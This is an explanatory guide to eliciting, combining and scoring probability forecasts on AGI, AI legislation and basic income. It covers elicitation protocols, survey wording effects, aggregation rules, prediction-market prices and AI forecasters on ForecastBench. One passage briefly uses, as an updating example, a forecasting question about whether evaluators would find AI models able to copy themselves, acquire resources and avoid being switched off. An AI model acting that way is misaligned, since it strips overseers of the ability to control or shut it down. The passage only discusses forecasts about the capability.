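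Participants then practise on ten or twenty questions whose answers the organiser knows, such as how many AI bills US states enacted in 2025, giving a range they are 90% sure contains each answer. Many people's ranges miss far more than one time in ten, and seeing this encourages them to widen the next set. In the tournament that produced the superforecasters, about an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, reproduces one season's training text, which runs to about 25 pages.

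Each participant now writes down their lowest plausible probability, then their highest, then their best guess, with reasons. Starting with the extremes makes it harder to settle on one figure and then defend it. Participants keep their estimates private because people tend to move towards the estimate of whoever speaks first or is most senior.

The organiser circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and the group discusses them. Participants then make a second private estimate. In this invented example, six people answer the AGI question:

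| Participant | First estimate | What they learned from the discussion | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | The question leaves out physical jobs such as nursing | 5% |
| B | 5% | Nothing new | 5% |
| C | 10% | OpenAI's data on real research tasks | 12% |
| D | 20% | Nothing new | 20% |
| E | 40% | The system may cost at most five times as much as a person | 25% |
| F | 70% | Passing exams is not enough | 30% |

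The range shrinks from 2–70% to 5–30%, but the median only moves from 15% to 16%. Most of the original disagreement arose because people were forecasting different events. If E and F had moved just as far without giving a reason, social pressure would be the more likely cause, and the first estimates would be the better record of what the group knew. An organiser should therefore keep the estimates from both rounds and the written reasons.

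### Four protocols

The session above is close to the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Three other protocols are widely used. Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley created SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the classical model.

| Protocol | Discussion | How the group's answer is made | Weight of each person |
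|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | No open meeting; participants see anonymous answers and reasons, then answer again | Usually the median of the last round | Equal |
| SHELF | A facilitator leads a meeting after private estimates | The group agrees on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the debate | No formula; persuasion decides |
| IDEA | Moderated discussion between two private estimates | An average of the second estimates | Usually equal; can depend on test results |
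| Classical model | Usually none about the estimates themselves | A weighted average | Depends on test results, and can be zero |

Delphi can handle groups too large for a meeting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, is a Delphi study of 272 experts. SHELF takes much more of each person's time, but gives a decision-maker one answer the whole group has agreed to.

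The classical model weights experts by their answers to the test questions. Experts usually give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point for each quantity, so the truth should fall outside their 5% to 95% range one time in ten, or about twice in 20 questions. An expert whose ranges really were 90% ranges would have only about a 1% chance of missing six or more, so someone who misses six gets almost no weight. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative. A range of 1% to 99%, for example, is very likely to contain the truth but gives almost no information.

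Trials support all four, though the evidence is uneven. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi and found that it beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists forecasting a new technology.

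To test IDEA, Victoria Hemming and colleagues split 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Their second estimates were better than their first, partly because discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording. Cameron Williams, Kevin Wilson and Nina Wilson compared SHELF, the classical model and equal weighting on estimates for a clinical trial. All three methods outperformed the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but this was a single exercise.

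Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the classical model on 33 professional studies. They used some of each study's test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, although the equally weighted ranges contained the truth more reliably.

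The classical model is harder to apply to AGI, because skill at short-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, may not carry over to forecasting AGI. Past bills make much better test questions for AI regulation. For AGI, two private rounds of estimates with all experts weighted equally are the safer default, because they don't depend on finding good test questions.

### How wording changes the answer

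Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* explains that it randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question. If the groups answer differently, the wording is the most likely cause.

The largest gap is between tasks and occupations. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

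| Edition | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date experts give for machines doing every occupation should be no later than the date they give for every task. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why it is so much later. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture the hardest cases, such as a judge or a surgeon, while "every task" makes them think of tests that AI already does well.

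The gap is smaller at the early end, but it still matters for forecasts about 2030. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, so its probability of AGI by 2030 was above 10% under one wording and below 10% under the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of a median. Its example range, which covers both tasks and occupations, runs from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

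Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a probability ("what is the chance by 2060?") or a year ("when does the chance reach 50%?"). A consistent person would express the same beliefs either way. In the 2016 edition, researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years when the definition is unchanged.

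People asked to name a year for AGI have to imagine it arriving, which may make it seem closer, while people asked about a fixed year can just give a low probability. Nobody has shown which form of the question gets more accurate answers, so a careful organiser gives each form to a random half of the group and reports both results. The AI Impacts survey gives each researcher the same form throughout, which avoids confusion but means that no individual has to face the inconsistency. A reader who sees only "experts say 2042" should find out which form produced that date.

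A third example is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% when the question covered any AI advances, and 10% when it covered only humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second cannot be more likely than the first, because losing control is one way AI advances could cause the disaster. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

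Answers can also drift when the wording stays the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the new sample in a 2019 survey gave a date for high-level machine intelligence not significantly different from the 2016 survey's. But the date given by researchers who answered both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076. A 14-year change over three years in which AI was improving suggests that a large part of any such date is noise.

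Selection bias is a smaller problem than critics of the survey have claimed. About 15% of invited researchers replied in 2023 and 10% in 2024. People who worry about AI might be keener to reply, so AI Impacts left the topic of risk out of the invitation and paid respondents. Respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the median for all respondents. A bias in the other direction is harder to check. Researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less, so the survey probably includes too few of them.

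### Small probabilities

People usually give a round number when a survey asks for a percentage. Someone who thinks an event is barely possible writes 1%, and someone who thinks it deserves attention writes 5% or 10%. The commentator Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the quartiles for extinction or a similar disaster in the 2024 researcher survey were exactly 1%, 10% and 25%. A person whose real estimate is 0.02% has no obvious way to express it, and rounding it to 1% makes it 50 times too high, whereas rounding 52% to 50% does almost no harm.

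In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute measured how much a question's format can affect people's probability estimates. One group gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5%. Another group read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

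The second answer isn't necessarily better. The percentage scale may have pushed people's estimates up, but the lightning example could just as easily have pushed them down by making people think in hundreds of thousands. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it cannot separate their effects.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents mean something tiny when they write 5%. Someone who believes 0.0001% and wants a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also give 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were serious and the 5% ones were not. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. These are good reasons to treat 5% as a real opinion, but an answer of 1% is still ambiguous because it could mean anything from almost nothing to 1.4%.

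Several techniques help people express small probabilities:

- **Use a fixed denominator.** "1 in 200" lets people go below 1%, but it has its own problems. In a 1999 experiment, David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked several hundred women at a clinic which of two risks was larger. When the risks were rates per 1,000, 73% answered correctly, compared with 56% when they were in the form "1 in X". Some people probably see a larger X and assume a larger risk. Later experiments found that 1 in 200 also feels more likely than 5 in 1,000, though they are equal. The safest format shows both.
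- **Compare the event with known chances on both sides.** Rolling two sixes with two dice has a chance of about 3%, seven heads in a row 0.8%, and ten heads in a row 0.1%. A participant can decide whether a worldwide basic income by 2030 is more or less likely than ten heads in a row. Dice and coins work better than lightning because they cover the whole range and don't suggest that the answer should be tiny.
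- **Give small numbers more room.** On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 0.1% to 1% is the same as from 1% to 10%. Another design, which health researchers published in 2000, draws a magnifying glass over the part of the line between 0% and 1%. Both make it easy to mark 0.02%, but people also tend to choose the middle of any scale, so the endpoints can influence the answer.
- **Ask for the steps.** Someone who says 1% for a basic income in a large economy can be asked for the chance of a bill, then of its passage, then of its funding. If the product is 0.01%, they have to change either the steps or the total.

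No question format has been shown to give the most accurate answers for events like these, because too few of them have happened. If a decision depends on whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, the organiser should ask in two formats and treat the gap between the answers as part of the uncertainty.

### Questions that nobody can settle soon

People have less reason to think carefully when nobody can check their answers. A question about 2100 won't be settled in time to reward anyone for a good answer, and a question such as "how much would a law reduce the risk?" may never be settled.

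When experts disagree about a distant risk, one remedy is to look for an earlier event that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One group put it at 25% and the other at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of reading, forecasting and debate, they understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. They then estimated how various events by 2030 would affect their views. By these estimates, learning whether even the most informative event had happened would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

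One of those questions shows why. It was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. Consistency then requires them to lower their estimate slightly if it doesn't happen:

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091%

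The most likely result is no such finding, which would therefore lower their probability from 0.1% to 0.091%. The two groups disagreed much less about a wider set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years, to which the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute was about timing, which a question with a single deadline would have hidden.

Reciprocal scoring is a different remedy. An organiser forms two groups of skilled forecasters that cannot communicate with each other, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to be competent and honest can best predict its median by estimating the truth as well as they can. They also have a reason to consider evidence they would otherwise ignore.

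Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the method in 2021. They randomly assigned people to different payment rules and used questions that would soon have answers, so that they could check the forecasts. People paid for predicting other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the outcome, and both groups did better than people whose pay did not depend on accuracy. In a second study, two teams used the method to estimate how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, a question with no observable answer, and reached similar estimates.

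That agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the teams were right, because two groups that read the same sources can make the same mistake. The method also works badly when one estimate is already well known. If everyone knows that AI researchers say 2042, the easiest way to predict another panel's answer is to guess a year close to that. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing groups with different backgrounds and by asking for a private opinion before the prediction.

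### When a share of votes looks like a probability

Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers a list of options for when AGI would arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% expected AGI by late 2031, but that doesn't mean the researchers' average probability was 66%. If those 66% were each 51% sure and everyone else gave it a 1% chance, the average would be 34%.

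LEAP made a similar mistake in 2025 with its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's report described the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

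Readers on a forum for effective altruists objected that nobody had been asked for that chance. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Their best answer depends on the question and on how the organiser scores it:

| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance of rapid progress? | 23% |
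| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", with a penalty for the squared error? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", with a penalty for the absolute error? | 20%, the more likely of the two shares |

LEAP used the squared error. Under the same assumptions about the panel, a panellist who answered 23% would have given rapid progress only about a 4% chance. A panellist's answer equals their probability of rapid progress only if they expect the future panel to be unanimous and right.

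The institute accepted the objection and by early December 2025 had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a result to score forecasts against. It also said the report's main findings rested on other evidence. Both points are reasonable, but the correction doesn't fix the data. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did the same, so the 23% mixes answers to different questions. A better survey would ask for each person's own probability of each scenario, then for the share of the panel that would choose each scenario if it happened. The first answer would show what people believe, and the institute could score the second.

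### Common faults and how they show in the data

An organiser can find most of these faults by looking at the individual answers, which is a good reason to publish them alongside the median.

| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| People read the question in two ways | Answers form two clusters, and the written reasons describe different events |
| People use a number to mean "I don't know" or "very unlikely" | Spikes at 50%, 5% and 1%, with few answers between them |
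| The wording pushes answers one way | Random halves of the group get different wording and give clearly different medians |
| People judge each event separately | A narrow event gets a higher probability than a broader one that includes it |
| People are too sure | The truth falls outside their 90% ranges on far more than a tenth of the practice questions |
| A senior participant sways the group | Second estimates move towards one person's figure, with no new reasons |
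| News arrives during the survey | Early and late replies differ, with a break on the date of the news |
| Keen people reply more often | The median changes after the organiser removes those with a strong prior interest |
| People get tired | Later questions get more blanks, quicker replies and repeated numbers |
| The organiser reports votes as probabilities | The published figure is a percentage of people, and the original question never mentions chance |

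## Combining forecasts, market prices and AI forecasts

Most elicitation protocols end with several probabilities, and readers usually want one. Suppose three people forecast AGI by the end of 2030, on the same definition, and give 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 28%, and the median is 20%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for three people is the cube root of their odds multiplied together:

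0.053 × 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.0197, and its cube root is about 0.27

Odds of 0.27 convert to 0.27 ÷ 1.27, or about 21%.

Any of these is usually safer than picking one forecaster. In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed more than 200 studies and found that combining forecasts nearly always improved accuracy, and that a simple average often did as well as more elaborate methods. This is partly arithmetic, because if the penalty is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, the mean forecast's penalty is never larger than the average of the individual penalties. For the three people here, the average penalty would be 0.57 if AGI arrives, compared with 0.51 for the mean forecast. If AGI doesn't arrive, the penalties would be 0.13 and 0.08.

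### Which average to use

The mean is the right choice when forecasters hold rival theories, one of which is correct, and nobody knows which. Giving each theory a one-third chance produces exactly 28%. The mean also keeps related forecasts consistent, which the median may not. Here three people split their probability of AGI between two periods:

| Forecaster | 2027–28 | 2029–30 | All four years |
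|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| C | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

Each person's figures add up, and so do the means, but the medians don't. Anyone who published all three medians would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss whatever happens.

The geometric mean of odds suits people who reason in a similar way but have weighed the evidence differently. New evidence multiplies odds by its likelihood ratio, so if everyone agrees on that ratio, updating the forecasts before or after combining them gives the same result. If all three original forecasters see new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, their forecasts rise to 14%, 43% and 82%, and the geometric mean of those odds gives 45%. Tripling the odds of the original combined forecast of 21% also gives 45%. The order does matter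 when averaging probabilities. The mean of the three new forecasts is 46%, but tripling the odds of the original mean of 28% gives 54%.

The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to extreme answers:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 60% | 28% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.01%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 3% |
| 0%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 0% |
| 5%, 20%, 99% | 41% | 20% | 52% |

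The geometric mean of odds gives a combined forecast of 0% if even one person answers 0%. That is a serious problem in surveys, where 0% often just means "very unlikely". The median is safer for surveys, and also when a few people may have misread the question. The geometric mean of odds is a good default for a small panel that has discussed the question and can defend its low probabilities.

No rule for combining forecasts helps if they describe different events. The average of a forecast for the Metaculus "general" question and one for LEAP's definition does not estimate the probability of any defined event.

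### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

Researchers who run forecasting tournaments often move the average forecast closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. The usual method raises the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, 80% becomes 89%, 21% becomes 12% and 50% stays the same.

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts, using those of more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. Averaging the forecasts in log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and then extremizing the result (moving it further from 50%) beat several widely used methods. The same year, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons why extremizing helps. First, random errors near the ends of the scale can be larger in one direction than the other. Someone who ought to say 2% can be 20 points too high but only 2 points too low, so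 errors pull the mean towards 50%. Second, each person knows only part of what the group knows, and is therefore more cautious than someone with all the evidence would be.

The adjustment makes the combined forecast worse when forecasters already share their evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 5% base rate and each see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, so both arrive at 21%. If their evidence is independent, someone who knew both pieces would multiply the base-rate odds by 25 and reach 57%. If they saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should still be 21%.

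The usual adjustment gives 12%, which is wrong in both cases because it moves the forecast away from 50%, although the evidence had moved both people up from 5%. For events with a low base rate, any adjustment should move the forecast away from the base rate instead, as the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden have proposed.

Forecasters of AGI mostly read the same METR charts and company reports, so an adjustment has little separate evidence to recover. Organisers also choose the power used in the adjustment by testing it on closed questions, and almost no AGI questions have closed. It is better not to adjust an AGI average. A small adjustment is easier to defend for a forecast about a bill, where a lobbyist, a Senate aide and an election analyst may each know something the others don't.

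### One number, two camps

In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate about AI catastrophe, one camp put the probability at 25% and another at 0.1%. If the camps were the same size, the mean would be about 13% and the geometric mean of odds would give about 2%, but neither camp believed either figure. The median would be unstable, because one person changing sides could move it from one camp's answer to the other's.

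A single figure also doesn't show how the forecast is likely to change. A group whose members all say 28% has the same mean as a group split evenly between 5% and 51%. If events discredit one camp in the second group, its average will move close to 5% or 51%. Anyone planning a budget around the forecast should know in advance that it could move that far.

A compact report of the three-person forecast could read: "Median 20%, mean 28%, range 5% to 60%; three forecasters, December 2026. The lowest expects human judgement to remain a bottleneck in AI research. The highest expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2028." For a larger group, the report should give quartiles instead of the range, and a chart of all the answers will show whether they form one cluster or two. The range shows how much the forecasters disagree. It isn't a margin of error, because three people who read the same misleading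 chart could agree closely and all be wrong.

### Market prices as probabilities

Prediction markets combine opinions without anyone choosing an averaging rule. A trader who thinks an event has a 30% chance expects to gain 13 cents by buying a 17-cent contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Such purchases raise the price until buyers and sellers balance, and people usually read the resulting price as a probability. Traders who stake more money have more influence, whether they know more or are just richer.

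Market prices can be good probabilities when many people trade and the question will be settled soon. Fortune (2026) reported Kalshi's claim that events its traders price at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time. After the November midterms, Polymarket said that the candidate with the highest price on the eve of the election had won in 98.4% of races, according to WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026). That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most House seats are safe for one party and their winners were easy to predict.

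Three months before the election, Kalshi's prices favored the wrong candidate in 25 House races, four Senate races and three governor's races. A New York Times review cited by WGCU found that markets did better close to Election Day but were no more accurate than polls for most of the season. A contract on an AI law or a basic income by 2030 is much further from its deadline than those races were.

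Famous misses are weaker evidence about the accuracy of prediction markets than tests covering hundreds or thousands of contracts. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* recounts that traders gave Francesca Hong a 95% chance in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor and Flávio Bolsonaro about 80% in Brazil's presidential election, and both lost. After the Wisconsin result, Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara rightly wrote that "5% is not 0%", according to Fortune (2026).

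### Do outsiders cost too much or too little?

Kalshi's price data show that buyers overpay for contracts on unlikely outcomes. Those who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost more than 60% of their money. At that rate of loss, a 5-cent contract pays out only about 2% of the time. Researchers first documented this favourite–longshot bias at racetracks, where bettors also overpay for horses that rarely win.

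Shortly before the midterms, the Campaign for Accountability, a Washington watchdog group that campaigns on the subject, published a report claiming the opposite for primaries. It compared Kalshi's prices on the day before each of 645 primaries with the results. In the races it classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than their prices implied, according to HR NEWS (2026), which warns that this is a single analysis by an advocacy organisation.

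A 30% difference means that underdogs priced at 20% would win about 26% of the time. If the group had classed 100 races as competitive, all with underdogs at 20%, there would be a roughly 9% chance of 26 or more upsets even if the prices were accurate. Races in one year are also not independent, because a national mood that favours outsiders can cause upsets in many states at once. Angie Nixon's win from about 5% in the Florida primary in August may have been one of these upsets. The result also depends on which races the group chose to call competitive.

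Both findings could be true, because the losses on cheap contracts appear in data on many kinds of event, while primaries often have few polls and unpredictable turnout. For an AI law or a basic income, a forecaster should assume that a price below 10 cents is too high, unless they have a specific reason to think traders have overlooked something.

### Why prices of distant events stay too high

Traders have little reason to correct the price of an unlikely event that is years away. Suppose a contract on a basic income by the end of 2029 sells for 3 cents, and a trader is sure it won't pay. Selling it ties up 97 cents until the contract closes in three years, for a gain of 3 cents, or about 1% a year. A government bond that pays 4% a year is a better investment.

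At 4% interest, the price has to be much higher before selling is worthwhile, even for an event that cannot happen:

| Time until the contract closes | Lowest price at which selling beats the bond |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents |
| 3 years | 11.1 cents |
| 4 years | 14.5 cents |

Buyers tie up money too. If the true chance is 3% and the contract closes in three years, a careful buyer would pay at most 2.7 cents, and a careful seller would want at least 13.8 cents. Between those prices, both would do better with the bond. Only enthusiasts and people who like cheap bets with large prizes have a reason to trade, and they mostly buy. The price can therefore stay at 10 cents for years even though the true chance is 3%.

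The careful buyer's and careful seller's prices differ by about 11 cents at any probability. For an event with a 50% chance, the prices range from 44 to 56 cents, which is a tolerable error. For an event with a 3% chance, the higher price is more than four times the probability.

An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on money held in open positions, as Kalshi began to do in 2024. A trader reading a long-dated price should therefore check the exchange's interest rate. If the exchange pays 3% and bonds pay 4%, the 11-cent gap shrinks to about 3 cents.

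### Two thin markets on US AI law

The contracts on federal AI law that close at the end of 2026 show what happens to prices when few people trade. Polymarket's rules and Kalshi's overlap heavily. The prices of a yes in the spring and early summer were:

| Date in 2026 | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | 30% | |
| 30 May | 13% | |
| 3 June | 9% | 17% |

Kalshi's price moved between 17% and 28% from late May to mid-June.

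No event in those sixteen days explains the fall from 30% to 9% on Polymarket, and the passage of time alone would have lowered the price only to about 28%. On 18 May, the tracking site Orrery put total trading since the contract opened at $98,200, with no trades in the previous 24 hours and only $1,900 of open offers to buy or sell. By 3 June the total was $99,437, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, so only about $1,200 of trading accompanied a fall of 21 points. Orrery's *The market moved* recorded a 7-point drop to 23% in a single day and listed a trading volume of $151.51 beside it. Miller (2026) gives the 13% figure in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* and reads it as a sign of scepticism about federal regulation, but one person selling could equally have caused it.

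ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* shows that Kalshi's contract was smaller still, with $7,123 traded in total and $31 in the previous 24 hours. On 3 June a trader could have bought yes on Polymarket for 9 cents and no on Kalshi for 83, paying 92 cents for a pair that would return $1 if both exchanges resolved the same way. That is a gain of almost 9% in seven months, before fees. The trade would lose everything if Congress passed a limit that counted only on Kalshi, such as a ban on exporting AI software. With so few offers available, it would also have made less than $200, too little to attract anyone who could do the legal reading.

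Such differences also appear in larger markets. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) describes a study by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. The same contract could have different prices on different exchanges. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found that a small number of traders dominate election markets, although the sums staked are large. The group warns that bettors could manipulate prices. Even without manipulation, a market with five traders has the same statistical weakness as a survey with five respondents.

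In July, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the probability at 21%. That question also counts executive orders, which need no vote in Congress, so its probability should be higher than a market price for a statute alone. Averaging 9%, 17% and 21% would combine the probabilities of three different events.

In early December, both contracts expire in less than four weeks, and no law in force meets either one's rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the new Congress in January as the next opening for AI legislation, which is too late for both deadlines. The remaining way to meet the rules is a clause on AI models or their uses in a year-end law, such as the defence act.

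If the chance of a law had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, June's 9% and 17% would have shrunk to about 1% and 2% by 4 December. Congress passes many of its large bills in December, so the decline should be a little slower, and a fair price now is around 3 cents. Having money tied up should no longer deter sellers much, since selling at 3 cents earns 3% in under a month. But selling 100 contracts at that price earns only $3, so traders may not bother to correct a price that is too high, and a price of 6 or 8 cents would not be strong evidence that they know something.

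### What ForecastBench measures

Companies now sell AI forecasters, which are usually general language models with added software that makes them search for evidence, divide a question into parts and combine several estimates. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) describes a test of one from FutureSearch. The forecaster took five minutes and cost $8. It estimated a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, citing 212 sources. A rival from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

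Three similar answers don't show that any of them is right. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that have since closed. Software generates some of the questions from data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The others come from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and more often need judgement about one-off events. An entrant's score depends on the squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, adjusted for how hard its questions were.

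In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best, from Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above that median on the market questions. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15, also too high to rule out equal skill. In early results on the automatically generated questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

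Early in 2026, superforecasters still scored 0.40 on market questions against 0.59 for the nearest AI, where lower is better, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI has already reached parity, which isn't yet a win but probably came sooner than most of these people expected.

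### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that employs many of the superforecasters, disputes how much the result means. It sells human forecasts and is building AI forecasting tools, so it has a commercial interest in both. Its main objection is that nobody has given people and AI systems the same questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, and Warren Hatch of Good Judgment writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the institute confirmed to him that the newer systems had answered none of the same questions.

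To compare scores across the sets of questions, the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. A penalty of 0.10 on easy questions can reflect less skill than 0.15 on hard ones, so an error in the difficulty estimates could create a false lead or hide a real one. The institute says that this comparison grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

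Repeated entries are another problem. ForecastBench tests several systems every two weeks, and one superforecaster on the LEAP panel pointed out that, with enough attempts, one will beat the mark by chance. If twenty independent systems each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. This is a good reason to distrust the top entry alone, but luck is a weaker explanation when many systems score near the top.

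The most important objection for AGI and basic income is about which questions have been used to test AI forecasts. Good Judgment notes that the questions closed so far mostly have short deadlines and plenty of data, which favours an AI that can read hundreds of pages and look up every past value. Hatch says nobody has directly compared AI and human forecasters on questions with sparse data, such as how a government will respond to a new technology.

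People and AI systems have performed similarly in direct forecasting contests on short-term questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best people and the best AI systems are too close to rank overall, though AI has a slight edge in finance and people have one elsewhere.

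### AI forecasts of events years away

ForecastBench began in 2024, so nobody has been able to score a four-year forecast on it. Its results show that good AI systems can use public evidence to forecast the next few months about as well as a strong human crowd. The results don't show whether these systems can judge how much to trust a trend over four years, or choose a reference class for something without precedent. Existing track records don't show whether human superforecasters can do this either.

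Alexander ran into this when he asked how likely a US-China treaty to slow down AI was, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He didn't accept the figures, partly because AI specialists have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He also admitted that his own movement had put money and energy into such a treaty, which makes him a poor judge of the odds.

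The agreement between the two systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI forecasters often rely on the same few commercial models and read the same websites. Averaging five of them with five people may therefore give one opinion half the weight. It is safer to combine the AI forecasts first and count the result as one participant.

AI forecasters are more useful for the short-term questions that make up a long-term one. They can estimate whether the FRONTIER Act will leave committee by June 2027, or how long METR's measured time horizon will be next spring, and those forecasts can be checked soon. Because each run costs little, an organiser can also ask the same question in twenty different wordings and see how much the answer changes. If a system gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance in one wording and 40% in another with the same meaning, the organiser should report both.

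## Checking whether forecasters are calibrated

The squared gap that ForecastBench uses to score its entrants, averaged over many questions, is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The main alternative is the logarithmic score. Both are penalties, so lower is better. If p is the stated probability and ln is the natural logarithm, one question gives these penalties:

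| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Logarithmic | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but reports p. Their expected Brier penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report doesn't affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report exactly what they believe.

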